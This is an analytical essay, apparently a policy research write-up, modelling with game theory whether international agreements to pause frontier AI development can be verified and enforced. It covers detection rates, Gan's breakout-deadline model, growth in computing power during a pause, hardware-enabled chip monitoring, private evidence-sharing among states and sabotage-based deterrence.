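The next table gives the effective discount factor at δ = 0.98 for both ends of Epoch's interval, first if a permanent race begins the month after detection, and then if the other steps in the response take nine months, as in the earlier ten-month example. As before, deterrence requires a factor of at least 0.5.

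| Chance of detection within a year | Monthly detection rate | Time until others detect half of programs | Factor with immediate response | Factor with nine more months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 79 months | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 2.4% | 29 months | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 12.6% | 5 months | 0.86 | 0.72 |

At the median, deterrence works only if the response is almost immediate. If the response takes nine months longer, the chance of detection needed for deterrence rises from 22% to 31% a year. Both figures are well inside Epoch's interval, so it's unclear whether monitoring as good as today's would be enough.

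If 25% is instead the chance of detection within two years, the monthly rate falls to 1.2%, and the factor falls to 0.37 even with an immediate response.

Epoch's share describes chips, and the chance of detecting a whole program could be higher. If a diversion relied on four separate channels, each with a 25% chance of discovery within a year, investigators would have a 68% chance of discovering at least one. Stigler applied the same arithmetic to customers who reveal a secret discount. The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, and a government could protect all of them better than smugglers do.

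The calculation so far leaves out false alarms. Epoch's median assumption is that reports of smuggling are 80% accurate. That figure concerns the amount of smuggling reported, but if it also held for alarms about states, and inspectors watched as many honest states as cheating ones, four in five alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate α would then be a quarter of β, or 0.6% a month.

The earlier condition for a permanent race to deter cheating, β ≥ 2α + 2.04%, would then require a detection rate β of at least 3.2%, but β is only 2.4%. Cheating would be worth 143 points and complying 128, so the threat would fail even if the others responded immediately. To restore deterrence at the same accuracy, they would have to catch 39% of programs within a year.

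The result depends heavily on how common cheating is, which inspectors would not know. If only one state in ten were cheating, 80% accuracy would imply a false-alarm rate of less than 0.1% a month, and a detection rate of 2.4% would be just enough. The same record of correct accusations can therefore support or undermine an agreement.

Several weak sources of evidence could together deter a secret program even if none could do so alone. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 1% chance of exposing a program in any month, their combined chance would be 3.0%. If each also raised a false alarm in 0.1% of months, members would need a combined detection rate of 2.6% for their threat to work, so it would work. If each raised a false alarm in 0.2% of months, members would need 3.2%, and the threat would fail. The three sources may also fail together, because they all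 depend on whether the same small group of people keeps the secret.

### Does a program become easier to find over time?

The only explicit probability in the online discussion of Plan A came from a critic who thought it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover a secret program. He was discussing a different plan, in which the leading powers dismantle the industry that makes AI chips, and he gave no time limit. He also thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If his 70% applied to that period, the monthly chance of detection would be 1.99%, just short of the 2.04% that the running example requires. If it applied to ten years, the monthly chance would be 1.0%. Both figures assume that the monthly chance is constant, which is convenient but probably wrong.

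The AI Futures Project expects detection to improve. One of its members wrote that by 2040 in the scenario, observers are very confident that no secret program exists, thanks to better lie detectors and to verification that doesn't expose private data. Without those technologies, he still thought the others would very likely detect a program of the assumed size, but he was less sure.

Slow detection would matter less if a secret program needed many years to succeed. At Epoch's median detection rate, a program would have about a 6% chance of staying hidden for the ten years that Plan A estimates it would need. At a detection rate of 10% a year, the chance would be 35%. These odds may deter a state more than the discount factors suggest, because a small AI program, like a nuclear one, might yield nothing for years.

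Controls on new chips would also limit a hidden program. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. The secret stock could not grow, and it would shrink as chips failed. Scher and Thiergart note that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After five years at that rate, new chips would need about a tenth of the power for the same work, but a program limited to its original chips would not benefit.

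Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres will probably be the first part of verification to fail as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to break the agreement. Monitoring known chips would still work but would cost more.

For smaller sites, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on domestic authorities, who could examine sales records, interview technicians and require owners to report any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. Those powers would help if a company broke the limit without its government's knowledge. If the government itself ran the secret program, the authorities with the best chance of finding it would be working for that government.

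The time available for detection may also shrink. Gan calculates that if a country six months behind the leader had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

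## What changes when a successful breakout ends the game?

The repeated game is a poor model if a secret program can build on each month's progress until it achieves a breakout. Its owner might then disable rival programs or hold a lead that nobody could close, so a later race would no longer be a punishment.

If a successful breakout ends the game, deterrence depends on the chance of detecting the program before it succeeds. Suppose A's program becomes a breakout after 12 months and earns A 5 points a month from then on, whatever the others do. In the running example, a 2.04% monthly chance of detection was just enough to deter A when there was no deadline. With the 12-month deadline, that rate gives only a 22% chance of catching A in time, and the effective discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.19. Inspectors would need a 6.6% monthly chance of detection to raise the factor back to 0.5.

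Greater patience no longer solves the problem. A state that didn't discount the future at all would care only about the chance, q, that the others caught it in time. It would average 1 point a month if they did and 5 if they didn't, so it would comply only if

q ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

A 50% chance of detection within 12 months requires a 5.6% chance each month, and no amount of patience lowers that figure further. A slow response also does more damage. If the others needed nine months to act after detection, they would have to detect the program within three months, which would require a monthly chance of about 21%.

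### Gan's agreement game

Gan's model of an AI agreement centers on a deadline of this kind. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, have paused work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. The model covers a single review date, when the governments decide what to do next.

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret program. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country loses 27 × m points to monitoring and then chooses between keeping the pause and advancing in secret. When only one of them advances, inspectors may discover the secret program within the response window, w, and tell both governments. The other country can then keep waiting or restart its own program, which leads to a race. If the inspectors find nothing in time, the breakout succeeds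 and the game ends.

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 point to a country, and strategic control over the outcome is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race. A country loses 0.8 points if it develops AI and 0.2 if it pauses.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its breakout succeeds | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
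| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoners' dilemma. They are totals for the whole period after the review, so they aren't comparable with the monthly points in the running example. Each country gets 1.5 points more from a mutual pause than from a race, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs.

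The threat to restart is credible in this example because a country that discovers a secret advance gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. Restarting recovers 1.2 points of strategic value after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but extra spending and danger subtract 0.8.

### How much monitoring deters, and how much both sides will pay for

Findings arrive at random, so a secret program escapes notice for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). A country that expects its rival to comply can get 2.5 by complying too. Advancing in secret is worth

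3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

Complying is at least as good if e^(−mw) is no more than 1.5/2.2, which gives

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383.

The symbol ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, so deterrence needs at least 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. At that rate, inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a secret program in time. This minimum is lower than the 50% in the running example because a cheater here stands to gain 0.7 points and lose 1.5, whereas there the gain and loss are equal. It is still higher than the 25% a year that Epoch AI's assumption about chip smuggling implies.

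The countries will also refuse monitoring that takes away more than they gain from cooperating. They gain 1.5 points from cooperating and monitoring takes away 27m, so they will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Monitoring can be strong enough to deter and light enough to accept only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months. Gan calls this the critical window.

A 32% chance of detection deters a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes. A government could still try a breakout if its leaders valued control more than the inspectors thought, or were overconfident about staying hidden, and it would succeed 68% of the time. Limiting the chance of success to 10% would take ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country 5.2 points to protect a gain of 1.5. If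 the countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed 51% of the time. They could afford the 10% limit only if monitoring cost less than about 29% of what Gan assumes.

### Why the agreement has a clock

The 12-month window is the time the follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan took the figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and distilling American models (training its own models on their output).

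Catching up takes longer than the original lead because a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. Suppose its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, and copying closes a fraction f of whatever gap remains. After the leader halts, the follower catches up in

ln(1 + u) / f months,

where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had kept pace six months behind would take 12 months if u were about 3.9, so that copying supplied 80% of its progress. In Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, the share is 81%.

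During the pause, neither country's capability changes, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's research would therefore run twice as fast after one year as at the start, and four times as fast after two. A secret program launched later in the pause would catch up with the leader sooner, even though the capability gap had not changed. The last column of the table applies the 10% limit on a breakout's chance of success to each date.

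| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Findings a month needed for the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 0.27 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

At month 18, cooperation is worth only slightly more than the 1.0 from a race. The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9, the last date at which the model supports cooperation. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a secret advance, but it would be so burdensome that both countries would rather race.

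Inspectors who were fast enough when the agreement began could therefore become too slow even if they kept working at the same speed. The ten months from first trace to response in the opening example would fit inside the window at the start of the pause, but not after about month 7.

The last supportable date moves a long way when Gan changes his assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
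|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could avoid some of that loss by agreeing on a response in advance and keeping their research teams ready. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by more than a year. The 31.8-month limit in that row comes from the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader's scheduled restart would come before a secret program could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

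Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. Gan's simulations suggest it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying this reduction to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The leader has extra time in the example because the follower must first close a six-month gap. As noted earlier, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, which is less than the critical window, so the agreement could not start. Halving the monitoring cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months and makes an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

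If the two countries were equal in capability as well, a secret program would be ahead from its first day. The deadline then depends on how large a lead a state needs for a decisive advantage. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. If the decisive lead were 12 months, the window would be 12 months at first. After a year of the pause, research would run twice as fast, and a secret program would cover the same ground in

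12 × log₂(1 + 1/2) = 7.0 months.

Cooperation would be supportable until month 12.4. If a six-month lead were decisive, cooperation would never be supportable. Nobody knows how large a decisive lead in AI would be, or whether one exists, so its size may be the most important number in the model for two equal powers.

Unequal stakes also make the last date earlier. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement and the last date falls to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. The same problem arises in Fearon's model of unequal treaties.

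### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. These values strongly affect how long cooperation can last. Under his formulas, cooperation would be supportable until about month 30 if control were worth 3 points instead of 4, and until about month 11 if it were worth 8. A government that believed "whoever wins SI wins" would be closer to the second case, so month 18.9 is weak evidence of how long a real agreement could last.

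If governments think a race is more dangerous, they gain more from avoiding one, but the leader's threat to restart becomes less credible. The payoff table uses lower chances of catastrophe than the AI takeoff scenario in the rest of Gan's analysis, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. If governments believed that figure, the leader would rather wait than restart after discovering a secret program. The follower would know this, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause would make a race less deadly, so the threat would become credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation could be sustained from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain less from avoiding a race. At the baseline monitoring cost, they would give up on the agreement almost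 immediately.

In the earlier models of detection lags, greater danger strengthened deterrence, but those models assumed that cheating would be punished. Once the victim has to choose whether to race, greater danger makes cheating less attractive but also makes the threat to race less believable.

The model also has only one review date. It leaves out the future cooperation that a cheater would lose, which the repeated game depends on, and Gan notes that repeated renewals could make agreement easier. But renewals could also make it harder. If both governments expected cooperation to fail at month 19, complying at month 12 would be worth less than 2.5 points, because it would no longer lead to a full pause. The last supportable date would then probably move earlier, for the same reason that cooperation unravels in a repeated game with a known final month. Gan's remedies are a detection standard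 that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart or additional safeguards. An earlier restart would require the parties to settle in advance how the pause ends, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds it still unclear which conditions should decide when the limits relax.

In Gan's model, inspectors never make a false accusation. Suppose instead that false findings arrive at a steady rate throughout the 36-month pause and each one starts a race. At 1% a month, honest countries would have a 30% chance of a false finding before the pause ended. A mutual pause would then be worth 2.05 points before the cost of monitoring, instead of 2.5. Deterrence at the start would need 0.052 findings a month, but the countries would pay for no more than 0.039. The agreement could start only if the rate of false findings were below about 0.6% a month. The earlier example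 in which inspectors visited suspicious data centres gave a rate of 0.5%, which leaves almost no margin.

Even with perfect inspectors, a race remains an equilibrium, as in the repeated game. The governments would still need some other reason to expect each other to cooperate.

Being overtaken also might not end the game. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause passes the frozen leader after 12 months. Even if the leader waited the full 36 months, it would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. This is because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is in front, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. If only finishing first matters, the follower in this example therefore cannot threaten a successful breakout. The breakout matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself,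 for example because the follower could use it to attack or coerce the leader.

Finally, the model assumes that capability stays frozen during the pause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that controls on computing power alone would not freeze it, because data and algorithms also drive progress. It therefore proposes adding limits on research that would advance frontier capabilities. If algorithms improved anyway, a secret program could catch up sooner than growth in computing power implies.

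### How much computing power builds up during a pause?

Gan's clock runs because the countries keep building data centres they have promised not to use for frontier development. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to Plan A, calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 under the plan, and another 100-fold by 2040. The essay cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, meaning a rapid rise in capability driven by AI systems that improve AI. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run about 25 times as fast as it would have without the pause. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast, and a process that would have taken a year could finish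 in a day.

If a 12-month response window shrank 25-fold, it would last about 15 days. Under Gan's condition, deterrence would then need 0.8 findings a month, about 14 times the most that his two countries would accept. The participation limit might be higher in 2033 than in his example, but it would have to be about 14 times as high for deterrence to work.

Under Plan A, computing power would grow fastest before the pause in frontier capability scheduled for 2035 to 2040. According to figures from the AI Futures Project that Forethought quotes, it would grow about fivefold a year until 2033, slightly faster than in Gan's example, and only about 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year from 2034. At 1.6-fold a year, the growth that takes 18.9 months in Gan's example would take 57 months. The pause lasts 60 months, so growth during the pause itself might be slow enough. But the window would be much shorter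 than 12 months when the pause began, because most of the rapid growth would already have happened.

A cheater could exploit algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies could study new algorithms if they published them, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a cheater could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. Over time, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips for a dangerous program, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

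The AI Futures Project accepts that idle computing power could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement ended. It therefore proposes ways to make a cheater lose its chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without attacking its rival's territory. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages, and vice versa. In Gan's terms, these measures would reduce what a detected cheater keeps and lengthen the time it needs to catch up.

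Forethought doubts that the plan would work fast enough. If detection took several days, an intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its best models and algorithms elsewhere before the strike. Carrying out the threat could also leave the victim worse off, because each country would keep some chips in storage beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what it held before the deal. Destroying everything else would cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to about a tenth, so China would have less reason to strike after an American breach.

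Forethought would rather start by halting growth in computing power and letting algorithms improve slowly. In Gan's model, the window would then stop shrinking, because a secret program launched in the third year would have no more chips than one launched in the first. But algorithms leak to secret programs more easily than chips do. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, though it argues that governments could add chips later far more easily than destroy data centres they had already built.

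An agreement that collapses after a few years could also do more harm than no agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause might use up the political will for a better one and leave more computing power for the race that followed. It still says a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing.

### A model of agreements that rely on hardware

Monitoring built into AI chips could produce findings much faster. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, study a security processor attached to each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden uses. They include a simple model of when an agreement relying on these processors would be stable.

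Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states. Winning an AI race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability D, and the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability W if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay if

U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a U of at most 1.5 and a D of at least 10%. They base the value of D partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, the agreement is stable if the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning.

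Fast detection keeps W close to 50%, because the other side starts racing almost immediately. The model doesn't calculate how W depends on detection. But if a cheater always won when it escaped detection until the deadline and had an even chance otherwise, W would be below 74% only if the others had at least a 52% chance of detecting it in time. That threshold is just above the 50% in the running example and well above Gan's 32%.

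The result depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If it were worth 2 instead of 1.5, W would have to be below 56%, which would require an 89% chance of timely detection. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit on W would fall to 68%.

The model can also show whether a leading state would sign. A state with an 80% chance of winning an open race would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it gets from an equal agreement. The other side could win it over by offering slightly better terms. Such concessions have a limit, however, because a smaller share gives the state making them more reason to cheat. Gan's follower is the more tempted party for the same reason.

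Chips could report violations or prevent them. If they only report, all members can return to a race as soon as one cheats, which keeps the cheater's advantage small. If the chips prevent violations, a state that secretly found a way around the controls could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips still obeyed. The rivals might take a long time to disable their controls, so W would be higher. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on reporting would probably be more stable. They make an exception for a breach that could decide the race before anyone could respond, but say it would have to succeed within perhaps a few hours, which they didn't find plausible in 2025.

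Forethought's estimate for 2040 comes close to that exception. If a year of progress could happen in a day, a government might have too little time to respond even if chips reported violations immediately. Growth in computing power during a long pause could therefore make the more stable design the less stable one, unless the parties limited that growth or switched to chips that enforced the rules.

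The two models differ on how the risk of catastrophe affects deterrence. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher risk always makes cheating less attractive, and above a certain level of risk cooperation is stable however likely the cheater is to win. These results hold because the other state always returns to the race after it detects cheating. In Gan's model, a government that believes the race would probably be fatal may refuse to join it, even if inspectors have found the secret program in time.

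## Will states share their evidence and act on it?

A government that finds a secret program in time still has to decide whether to reveal what it knows. Its partners then have to believe the evidence, and someone has to act on it. Most of the models so far skip these steps by assuming that every member sees the same alarm and follows an agreed rule. In practice, each government would rely partly on its own satellites and informants.

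### When each state sees only its own evidence

Under *private monitoring*, each player sees its own signal and doesn't know what the others saw. The permanent trigger strategy can then fail even if the signals are fairly accurate.

Suppose A and B monitor each other. Each state's system raises an alarm in 1% of months when the other state complies and in 10% when it cheats. Neither state sees the other's alarms, and the errors are unrelated. Each plans to race forever after its first alarm. If both carried out this plan, the agreement would be worth 107 points to each, and a state that started a secret advance would get only 84, so the threat would deter cheating.

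Suppose A gets an alarm in the first month. B had no reason to cheat, so A concludes the alarm is false. A also knows that B has almost certainly seen nothing and will hold back next month. A can expect about 106 points if it ignores the alarm and 84 if it starts to race, so it ignores the alarm. B would do the same, so neither state would ever punish the other and both could cheat freely. A shared alarm avoids this problem because each state expects the other to race and gains nothing by holding back alone.

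A's threat is no more believable later on. After a few quiet years, A would see about an 11% chance that B had already started to race because of a false alarm of its own. A new alarm would raise that chance to about 55%, but A would still expect more from ignoring the alarm (70 points) than from racing (65 points). In the first month, A would carry out its threat only if there were at least a 73% chance that B had seen the same alarm.

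In the delayed-response strategies of Fudenberg and colleagues, players wait to respond until everyone has probably seen the evidence. If state B had a 25% chance each month of discovering what state A knew, A would have to wait five months to be at least 73% sure that B knew it too. That wait would add to the detection lag.

Sugaya (2012) proved a folk theorem for general private monitoring, so in theory sufficiently patient players can cooperate without a shared signal. But his proof uses strategies much more elaborate than a simple trigger, and two governments would be unlikely to arrive at them without discussion.

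### How communication helps

Players can turn private evidence into shared evidence by telling one another what they have seen. In some settings they can't cooperate without doing this. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, studied firms that cannot see their rivals' price cuts but can learn something about them from their own sales. They constructed equilibria in which the firms voluntarily report their observations, and proved folk theorems for these equilibria.

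However, a member might hide an alarm to avoid a costly race or invent one to collect compensation. Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (1998) showed that having to reward honest reporting can make cooperation less efficient when signals are imperfect.

One solution is to keep a member's report from affecting its own payoff. In the earlier example of a three-member project, every accusation against A brought B and C 11 points each. The members could instead have A pay C only if B accuses A, and pay B only if C accuses A. Neither accuser would then gain from its own accusation, unless B and C agreed to accuse A together.

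With only two states, there is no third member to receive the payment, but an accused state could be required to pay 22 points into an outside fund. This would deter cheating without rewarding the accuser. But with a 1% false-alarm rate, each state would lose an average of 0.22 points a month to the fund, leaving it with 2.78. That is also the most each state could average with a shared alarm that had the same error rates. Compte shows that players can reduce such losses by delaying their reports, for much the same reason that issuing one verdict every six months can do less damage than issuing one every month.

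These models also assume that everyone reports publicly and at the same time, as Aoyagi (2005) points out. If B spoke first, A would learn something before deciding what to report. Intelligence agencies normally share information selectively and when it suits them. An independent inspectorate could collect sealed reports and publish only its conclusion, but the agencies would have to trust it with their secrets.

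### Why a government might keep quiet

Sharing evidence can also destroy its source. An informant may be arrested, or the cheater may learn which of its communications others can read. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites work by Carnegie and Carson on this *disclosure dilemma*. A state that reveals a violation may lose its ability to detect the next one, and may also weaken other states' incentives to comply, perhaps because they learn that cheating is common.

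In the earlier example, three weak sources together detected 3.0% of programs a month, more than the 2.6% that deterrence required. If the agreement survived an accusation but one source was lost, the other two would detect 2.0%, less than the 2.4% then required. A government that used its evidence once could therefore lose the ability to deter later cheating.

The United States and China have no channel for sharing evidence of this kind. The American proposal for a notification system covers AI incidents that could threaten national security, and Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A government could use such a system to warn of an accident without discussing whether its partner had broken a limit. The article also reports that three American agencies had recently accused six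 Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract output from American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless". A dispute about a secret AI program could also end in accusation and denial unless the parties had agreed beforehand what would count as proof.

### Forgiving a partner who probably complied

If both governments see the same alarm, then in Green and Porter's model they know that nobody cheated, yet they are supposed to punish each other anyway. Both would be better off if they met and agreed not to.

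In the running example, the agreement requires a 15-month race after an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 10% detection rate. When the race begins, the future is worth about 116 points to each state, but it would be worth 139 if they agreed to cancel the race. Economists call such a deal *renegotiation*. If the states expect to renegotiate after every alarm, they have no reason to fear one, and the original agreement fails.

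A severe enough punishment can deter cheating even if members sometimes cancel it. With a 15-month race, they could cancel only about 2% of punishments before cheating became worthwhile. With a 24-month race they could cancel about a third, and with a permanent race about 74%. The last figure matches the earlier lottery, in which about one alarm in four led to a permanent race, but here the uncertainty comes from the governments' resolve instead of a random draw. This works only if governments are no more likely to forgive a cheater than an innocent state, and a cheater with skilled diplomats could be forgiven more often.

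A better remedy is a punishment that the punisher wants to carry out, such as compensation, which the state receiving it has no reason to cancel. But compensation requires evidence that identifies the suspect.

The history of arms control suggests that governments do hesitate. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complains that Washington is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This account is partisan, but it fits the Soviet biological weapons case, in which 13 years passed between suspicion and an effective response. Hesitation may also have been sensible, since a government that acts on uncertain evidence can lose a useful agreement.

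### Sabotage instead of a race

A state might be more willing to act if its response also protected it from the danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner dominance. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The responses would escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, strikes on data centres.

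Sabotage can remove the cheater's lead, so it may still work as a deterrent when the victim is too far behind to catch up in a race. If governments think that a race would probably be fatal, a threat of sabotage is also more believable than a threat to race, because the saboteur doesn't have to join one. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this deterrent needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only a shared understanding that each side can and will disable the other's project.

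AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires each side to know how far the other has got. Chips and data centres are visible, but they may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond, and many laboratories might contribute to it. Each side could also steal the technology through the spying that MAIM requires.

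These problems could cause both false alarms and missed threats. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for dominance and attack. If the United States overlooked a powerful new algorithm, it might respond too late. Each government would also know that the other might attack by mistake, which would give it a reason to attack first.

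Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They think most AI companies are fairly easy to spy on. They also argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so states needn't rely on espionage alone. AI systems might eventually carry out those inspections and report only whether a site was building a destabilising model. The two sides could also state in advance how they would respond to particular provocations, and build data centres far from cities to limit the harm from an attack.

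This reply makes MAIM depend on much the same verification as a negotiated agreement. It also leaves a problem with covert sabotage unresolved. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that training runs often behave unpredictably, which would help hide an attack. But a government that can't distinguish sabotage from an ordinary bug might blame its rival for a failure the rival didn't cause. It might also miss real sabotage, which would then do little to deter the next program.

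### Does any real chance of being caught deter?

People who design monitoring systems for AI chips sometimes borrow the idea of a *covert adversary* from cryptography, meaning one that wants to cheat without being caught. Unlike an attacker who doesn't mind discovery and can keep trying until something works, a state that wants to appear compliant has to avoid detection every time. According to this argument, imperfect monitoring can make cheating unattractive if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain.

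Random checks could expose a secret program even if inspectors check only a small share of computing jobs. Suppose a data centre runs a million jobs a day and inspectors check one in every 1,000 at random. If a secret program needed 5,000 forbidden jobs in a month, there would be a 99.3% chance that inspectors checked at least one of them.

But inspectors would also check about 30,000 honest jobs a month. A hardware fault or an error in the checking software might keep a record from matching. If this happened to one honest job in a million, about 3% of months would have a false mismatch. Treating each mismatch as proof of cheating would still deter the program, but a permanent race after the first mismatch would reduce the agreement's value from 150 points to about 90. If one honest job in 10,000 failed the check, inspectors would see an average of three false mismatches a month, and the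 agreement would collapse almost immediately.

They could instead raise an alarm only after eight or more mismatches in a month. The alarm would go off in 1.2% of honest months and in 55% of months with 5,000 forbidden jobs, which is enough to deter a program of that size. A program with only 500 forbidden jobs a month would trigger it in 2.7% of months, below the 4.4% needed for deterrence, so the cheater's mismatches could pass as errors.

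The covert-adversary argument therefore holds only if an alarm is clear evidence of cheating, or if members will punish one another without being sure. A cheater that can plausibly blame a malfunction loses much less by being caught. It could also practise on a copy of the monitoring equipment until its method worked reliably. Inspectors would benefit from testing the equipment too, because they need to learn which faults are common before they can recognise an unusual one.

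### What does an alarm prove?

How strongly an alarm suggests cheating depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand. Let π (pi) be that earlier probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability after an alarm:

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

The table applies the rule to two alarms from earlier examples. The one based on chip smuggling had a detection rate of 2.4% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. The inspectors' alarm had rates of 10% and 1%. The last column assumes that two independent sources, each with the same rates as the inspectors' alarm, both raise an alarm.

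| Chance of cheating before the alarm | After the smuggling-type alarm | After the inspectors' alarm | After two inspectors' alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 31% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 63% | 81% | 98% |
| 50% | 80% | 91% | 99% |

Two governments could see the same evidence and honestly disagree about what it showed. If a government trusted its partner and put the chance of cheating at 1% before the inspectors' alarm, it would still think the partner 91% likely to be innocent afterward. A government that was already suspicious would be almost certain that the partner was cheating.

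In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 points if both sides keep the pause, 1.0 in a race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival breaks out. If acting on an alarm always leads to a race, the country should act only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is cheating. A single alarm from inspectors would make it that sure only if it had already put the chance of cheating at 27% or more. An attack that might start a war would require still more confidence.

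Successful deterrence weakens the case for acting on an alarm. When states rarely cheat, most alarms are false, so governments that judge each alarm separately will ignore them, and cheating becomes safe again. If governments can't commit to a rule in advance, the likely result is some cheating and some punishment. Levenstein and Suslow found something similar in cartels, which often left price cuts unpunished.

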